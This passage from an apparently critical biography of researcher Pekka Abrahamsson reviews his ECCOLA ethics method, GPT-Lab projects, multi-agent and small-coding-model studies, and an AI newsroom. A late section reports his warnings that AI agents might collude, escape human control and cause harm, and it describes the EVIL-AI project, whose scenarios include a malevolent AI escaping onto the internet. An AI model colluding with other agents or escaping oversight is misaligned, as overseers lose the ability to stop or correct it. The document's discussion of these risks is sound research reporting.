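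The group's biggest change was to make the cards optional, after users ignored the instruction to go through the whole process each time. The blockchain developers used about six cards per cycle. This made ECCOLA easier to fit into a working day, in line with Abrahamsson's research on commitment, but it also let teams avoid the most difficult questions. Vakkuri and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether users were making informed choices about which cards to leave out.

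The three companies were a small maritime logistics firm, a very small data company and a multinational consultancy. They reported no trouble combining ECCOLA with their agile methods, but the researchers had not yet held formal interviews or collected the companies' cards.

### Does it lead to better systems?

A team can discuss ethics at length and still build a harmful product. In their 2021 article, Vakkuri and colleagues said they could not establish that ECCOLA produces ethical AI systems, partly because there was no accepted way to measure how ethical a system is. They claimed more narrowly that ECCOLA raises awareness of ethical issues and leaves a record of how developers dealt with them. The notes on the cards are reasonable evidence for both claims.

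The article is inconsistent about whether ECCOLA makes developers consider ethics more than they otherwise would. The researchers say they cannot argue this from their data because they had no control groups, but soon afterwards they say they can. They base this claim on the earlier RESOLVEDD trial and on their finding that most companies ignored ethics anyway. This evidence makes an effect likely but does not measure it. They suggest testing whether ECCOLA helps a company meet a particular set of guidelines, such as the EU's.

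Another danger is that developers will treat the cards as a checklist. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of ethical advocacy in software development, cites earlier research warning that checklist-style procedures can lead to "ethics-washing", where ethical language deflects criticism and nothing important changes. The warning is about such procedures in general and is not a finding about ECCOLA. ECCOLA's design partly addresses the problem, because the cards contain open questions and teams have to record their reasons, but a team in a hurry can still write token reasons.

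### The user-story experiment

The group did use controls in an experiment published in 2021, *How to Write Ethical User Stories?* (Halme, Vakkuri and colleagues). Fifteen teams of master's students spent six weeks building web applications for a real company and wrote 298 user stories for them. Nine teams used ECCOLA and six served as controls. The paper's summary gives the ECCOLA share as half, but the split was uneven because the researchers had merged some teams after students dropped out.

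The ECCOLA teams received four cards, on the people affected by the system, its reliability, its security, and privacy and data. The control teams' cards explained how to write user stories and did not mention ethics. The researchers then labelled the content of each story and scored its quality on six criteria, such as whether it was small, testable and independent of other stories.

| Measure | ECCOLA teams | Control teams |
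|---|---|---|
| Stories focused mainly on people | 61% | 31% |
| Stories focused mainly on technology | 38% | 65% |
| Stories mentioning usability | 29% | 9% |
| Stories mentioning security | 15% | 15% |
| Average quality score | 61% | 53% |

The ECCOLA teams wrote more about people, and their stories were somewhat better by ordinary agile standards. However, they paid no more attention to the subjects on their cards than the control teams did, as the result for security shows. Halme and colleagues reported this openly and suggested revising the cards. Their conclusion that the ECCOLA teams had considered ethics more is harder to accept, because a story about an easier menu, for example, is focused on people but has little to do with ethics.

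The ECCOLA students also had more experience of agile development, which could explain some of the difference in quality. The 298 stories came from only 15 teams, so one enthusiastic team could affect many of them. Selecting the right cards is an essential part of the method, but the researchers chose them, so the experiment did not test whether teams can do this.

Halme and colleagues defended the use of students by citing research that found no significant differences between students and professionals. That may be true of writing user stories, but it is less convincing for whether people will keep using ECCOLA, since students have a teacher who expects them to use it and seldom have a manager pressing for a quick release. The experiment shows that the cards can change what beginners write, but not whether a company would build the features they describe or whether those features would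 protect anyone.

The group continued to develop ethical user stories in industry. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) applied them to passenger flow in a project to digitalise a port terminal. In *Making ethics practical* (2023), Halme, Jantunen and colleagues refined the idea over three rounds of research with 689 stories from students and companies. This is good evidence that people can express ethical concerns as requirements, one of the group's original aims.

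No independent trial of ECCOLA appears to have been published. The closest thing to an outside assessment is a short description in the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI governance and engineering. According to the catalogue, ethical user stories make ethical requirements traceable throughout development but are difficult to scale to larger projects.

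## Generative AI, autonomous agents and his public views

After moving to Tampere University in 2023, Abrahamsson, whose research on AI ethics had focused on the people who build AI, began to study the use of AI to build software. In a talk that April, *Kannattaako ChatGTP:tä käyttää ohjelmistojen kehittämiseen* (Abrahamsson, 2023), he asked whether it was worth using ChatGPT to develop software. By August his new research group had a demonstration of AI agents writing software on their own, which he presented at an event of the European research programme ITEA. His slides, *GENAI4SE* (Abrahamsson, 2023), also listed problems to solve before such tools could spread more widely, including defective code, false advice, security threats, unclear ownership of the code and the high cost of large language models.

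### GPT-Lab

Abrahamsson founded the group, GPT-Lab, in June 2023. Others in Pori had similar ideas. In *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa*, the final report of a regional AI project that ended that August, Ihamäki and Kiljunen envisaged a ChatGPT laboratory and training centre in the city.

According to Tampere University's *GPT-Lab*, the group focuses on practical uses of generative AI and works mainly through design science, in which researchers build a tool for a practical problem and evaluate it. Muhammad Waseem, one of its vice-heads, told Tampere University that a quick demonstration is very different from a production system, which has to be reliable, secure and maintainable. The university describes closing that gap as the lab's main goal, so it is fair to judge the group's prototypes by the same standard.

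Rasku (2025), in *Optimointia Kehotemuotoilua*, counted 44 people in GPT-Lab in October 2025 and put its active funding at €3.75 million. Its head is Kai-Kristian Kemell, who had worked with Abrahamsson on ECCOLA, the card-based ethics method. Each of the Finnish sites, in Tampere, Pori and Seinäjoki, has a vice-head, and the group also lists locations in Sweden, Norway, Brazil, Tanzania and Ghana. According to Tampere University, Abrahamsson leads the research and raises much of the money. He also supervises doctoral researchers, manages staff, teaches and works with companies.

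Some of this work is local. He is the project instructor of GENT, which helps companies around Pori adopt generative AI, according to Tampere University's *Project team members*. Tampere University's *Project Events and News* describes two of the lab's products for small firms that must comply with the EU's AI Act: a guidebook, and an AI assistant called TESSA that answers questions about a company's own systems. In September 2025 the lab also began working with Pori's unemployment services to automate routine enquiries and case handling. The announcement predicted faster replies and less work for staff, but the project had just started and had no results yet.

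### When AI is no longer only a tool

Abrahamsson's current research starts from the idea that AI is "turning from a tool into an actor". A program that suggests the next line of code is a tool, because a developer decides whether to accept it. An agent might choose which file to change, write and test the change, and move on to the next task, making several decisions that a developer used to make. Abrahamsson argues that software engineering must therefore re-examine its assumptions about how to divide the work, who is responsible for it and how to ensure its quality.

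Responsibility is probably the hardest of these. Version control may record that an agent made a change, as it does for a developer, but a company still has to decide which person is responsible for it.

The main project on this subject is ANSE (AI-native software engineering), which Tampere coordinates jointly with the University of Jyväskylä. It aims to make AI part of the development process itself. According to Tampere University's *Professor Pekka Abrahamsson wants AI research to be visible* (2025), Abrahamsson and his fellow professor Tommi Mikkonen call it the world's first project that genuinely prepares for AI-native systems in software development. This claim seems hard to verify. A second project, AI Champion, began at the end of 2025 and applies agents to construction and building services. One of its questions is whether companies need large central systems if agents can carry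 information between their existing separate systems.

### Three agents and an ethics problem

*Can We Trust AI Agents?* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Agbese and colleagues, 2024), with Abrahamsson as last author, tested whether a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents with separate roles work on a shared task, could help build ethical AI. The team presented the paper at a conference in Vaasa in November 2025. The system ran on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

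The system had three agents, two instructed to act as senior Python developers and one as an AI ethicist. They took turns, each receiving the whole conversation so far, and every contribution had to follow the same structure of reply, reflection, code and critique. Each run lasted five rounds, or fifteen turns. The agents had no tools, so they could not run their own code or look anything up, and they would barely count as agents by today's usual definition.

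The researchers took three tasks from a public database of AI incidents. The first was a recruitment tool that would avoid the bias in Amazon's. The second was a deepfake detector, and the third was an image classifier that would not label photographs of Black people as gorillas, as earlier software had. The system attempted each task three times. For comparison, the researchers gave each task description once to GPT-4o, a larger model, in the ordinary ChatGPT interface.

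The agents produced between 1,414 and 2,178 lines per run, while ChatGPT produced about 80, none of them code. The paper's summary calls the agents' output "lines of code", but it was a mixture of discussion and code. The comparison is also uneven because the agents had fifteen turns. Two thousand lines per run is about 130 lines a turn, so most of the difference comes from letting the agents run longer. Their instructions also called for code in every turn, while ChatGPT received only the task description.

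The agents wrote functions for measuring bias and discussed user consent, transparency and data protection law. They also brought up the EU AI Act, which is not surprising because two of the three task descriptions and the ethicist's instructions mentioned it. GPT-4o identified the themes in the output, and no human analyst checked them.

To use the code, the researchers had to collect pieces of it from across the conversation. Some of it relied on an outdated software package, and one program tried to import components from a placeholder file called "your_module". Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested only whether the code ran, not whether the recruitment tool treated men and women equally, which was the point of the exercise. They acknowledged that this left the code's ethical quality an open question.

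The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a group of agents that includes an ethicist will write at length about ethics and put some of it into code. Like the notes on ECCOLA's cards, this output is not evidence that the product is fair. For future work, the researchers suggested giving the ethicist agent ECCOLA itself or the text of the relevant laws.

### How small can a coding model be?

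In 2023 Abrahamsson named cost, privacy and the difficulty of working inside a client's systems as obstacles to AI coding tools. A model small enough to run on a company's own computer could help with all three, if it writes good enough code.

Hasan, Waseem and colleagues (2025), again with Abrahamsson as last author, tested 20 small language models in *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation*. The *Journal of Systems and Software* published the study in June 2026, but the models date from 2022 to 2024. They have between 0.4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Each of the 20 tested models ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, in some cases a consumer card.

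Three of the five benchmarks consisted of Python problems with automatic tests. Each model attempted every problem ten times without seeing any worked examples. The main measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, so a problem solved in three of the ten attempts scores 30%. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The table gives average scores on the three Python benchmarks for six of the models.

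| Model | Parameters (billions) | Released | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 2.7 | February 2022 | 3% | 7% |
| InCoder | 6.7 | April 2022 | 10% | 19% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 6.7 | February 2024 | 67% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 | September 2024 | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | September 2024 | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | September 2024 | 65% | 77% |

Larger models generally did better, but Hasan and colleagues found that a 10% improvement could require nearly four times as much graphics memory. Speed differed much less, and the differences between the size groups were not statistically significant.

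Size did not fully explain the scores, though. The smallest Qwen model scored more than five times as high as InCoder, which had over four times as many parameters but was two and a half years older. The researchers attributed such differences to architecture and training quality. This is probably the most useful result for a company choosing a model. But if small models improved that much between 2022 and 2024, rankings that end in 2024 are a poor guide to what a company should install now.

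CodeGemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, scored 49% with one attempt and 74% with ten. The extra attempts are useful to a developer who already has good tests to identify the working version, but without tests, somebody has to read ten programs to find it.

The other two benchmarks covered several programming languages. The models tended to do better in Python, Java and PHP than in Go, C++ and Ruby, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers took this lack of significance as a sign that small models generalise across languages. That conclusion is a little too strong, because with only 20 models of very uneven quality, the tests could easily miss a real difference between languages.

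### From meetings to requirements

Abrahamsson also wants to use agents earlier in a project, when people are still deciding what to build. *From Meetings to Product Vision*, an article he published with Malik Abdul Sami and others in *IEEE Software* in 2026, presents MARARE, an approach that uses agents to turn meetings into a product vision, a short account of whom a product is for and what it should achieve. Tampere University says the wider research involves putting an agent into product vision meetings and building tools that generate requirements and prototypes from what people say there. The university's brief description includes no test results, so readers can't judge from it how well MARARE works.

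The idea fits his agile research well, since much of what developers and customers agree on in a meeting is never written down. An agent could record it and draft user stories from it. But people in such meetings often disagree or speak vaguely, and a fluent summary can hide this. A useful trial would compare the agent's product vision with what the participants thought they had decided.

### An AI newsroom and a parliament of agents

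Abrahamsson likes to build working versions of future institutions to study them. The best documented is an AI-run newsroom, a project he led with Laura Ahva, a professor of journalism studies, from February to December 2025. The Media Industry Research Foundation of Finland funded it.

According to Tampere University's *Newsroom led by AI*, the project's journalism researchers planned to interview 30 people in three newsroom positions about what they had done at work and how they justified it. They were looking for knowledge that journalists seldom write down, such as how they choose sources, weigh ethical questions and decide what counts as news. The computer scientists set out to build a program that would gather information from the internet and write articles, with a visual interface for managing it. The system would simulate an editor-in-chief, a news editor and a reporter.

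By December 2025 the team had built what Abrahamsson called a fully AI-driven newsroom, which operated around the clock. The 31-page final report, by Ahva, Abrahamsson and five others, came out on 1 April 2026. Its Finnish title describes it as an assessment of AI in journalism with recommendations. According to the project description, the recommendations were meant to cover what AI can do in a newsroom, what it cannot do, and what it would be unreasonable to hand over to it. The university's accounts of the project do not include the recommendations, the number of interviews completed or the share of articles that contained errors.

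The third question is the most interesting because it allows for the answer that people should keep a job even if a machine could do it. The plan also described an obvious weakness in the system. A program that collects its material online depends on what others have already published, while reporters also phone people and go to see things for themselves. The team hoped to find other ways for the program to gather information.

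The Digital Parliament is a simulation in which 200 AI agents process legislative proposals according to the procedure of the Finnish Parliament, which has 200 members. Tampere University describes it in a single line that doesn't include the model used, the agents' instructions or any results. A related project uses the minutes of city council meetings to predict whether proposals will pass. This is much easier to evaluate because the researchers can compare each prediction with the council's decision. A simulated parliament could pass a similar test on old bills, but matching past votes would not show that its debates were good or that agents should have a role in lawmaking.

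### What he has said about the risks

In June 2024 Abrahamsson warned that people could exploit AI agents to deceive others, and that agents might "conspire to group together", escape human control and do harm that would be difficult to stop. The statement appeared in Tampere University's *Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation grants €1.4 million to advance expertise* (2024). He repeated the warning in milder language in December 2025, saying that agents "can form groups" and "may break free to carry out undesirable actions". The change may only reflect editing or translation.

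The warning combines two dangers. Criminals could use obedient agents, for example to send thousands of convincing phishing messages, or the agents themselves could act against what people want. The first danger needs policing and better security, while the second needs ways to test and restrain the agents. Abrahamsson did not estimate how likely either was or explain how agents would escape.

The 2024 statement announced EVIL-AI, a four-year project on the negative effects of AI agents. The project received €1,413,000 from the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, the largest grant in that funding round. Henri Pirkkalainen, a professor of information and knowledge management, leads it. The other two grant holders are Abrahamsson and Johanna Virkki, who works on gamification. The plan covered chatbots, service robots and virtual-reality avatars, and scenarios such as phishing, disinformation and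 a malevolent AI escaping onto the internet. The three also intended to assess how governments regulate AI.

All three agreed that dealing with the risks of AI after they appear is not enough. Abrahamsson added that research across several disciplines was the only viable way to understand them. His current profile describes EVIL-AI more narrowly, as a project on the misuse of AI against children and young people, which is closer to the first danger than to the second. EVIL-AI also helped fund the study of the three agents and the ethics problem, but that study tested whether agents could be helpful and gave them no opportunity to escape.

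In the December 2025 interview, Abrahamsson called AI a "tireless assistant" that writes code in languages hardly anyone still knows and can supply recipes for a bread machine. He also said that it tends to "lie or hallucinate", which makes AI literacy, by which he means critical thinking, a core civic skill. He said that a company could securely give all its data to an AI system and have it explain the results to everyone from the chief executive to frontline staff. Two years earlier he had listed security and privacy as unsolved problems, and he did not explain what had changed.

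On regulation, Abrahamsson and four co-authors gave a clear verdict in the title of a conference paper published in March 2025, *The EU AI Act is a Good Start But Falls Short*, which is listed in Tampere University's *Pekka Sillberg*. In his April 2023 slides, he quoted the open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The quotation followed a slide on whether ChatGPT was just hype, and it does not mean that he supported a pause. He did not predict in either of his two statements on agents how many jobs AI would eliminate or when it might surpass people.

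### Zero-human organisations and governed autonomy

Abrahamsson worries about agents escaping control, but he also studies "zero-human organisations", by which he means companies and services that agents run almost entirely. He wants to know what such organisations would mean for work, management and business.

His answer to the apparent contradiction is what he calls governed autonomy. The question, as he puts it, is how much decision-making power to give agents and how to oversee what they do, especially in organisations where mistakes are costly. Suppose that agents run a small company's invoicing. They might send reminders on their own but need a person's approval to take a customer to court. The company would also need a log of their decisions, and someone with the authority to switch them off. (The example is invented; his profile sets out the goal, not a finished set of rules.)

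He also argues that simulations let people study future systems before they become part of everyday life, which is consistent with his view that researchers should look for risks before they appear. For example, it is much safer to study how a group of agents behaves in a mock newsroom than in a real bank.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it does not fully remove the tension. GPT-Lab also exists to get generative AI into companies, and a successful demonstration may encourage a firm to copy the automation without the oversight. Oversight is also harder in an organisation with fewer people, because someone has to understand the work well enough to notice the agents' mistakes. Abrahamsson's warning about postponing ethical questions in prototypes applies here too, because the designers of a company without people would need to decide, before starting the agents, who can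 stop them.
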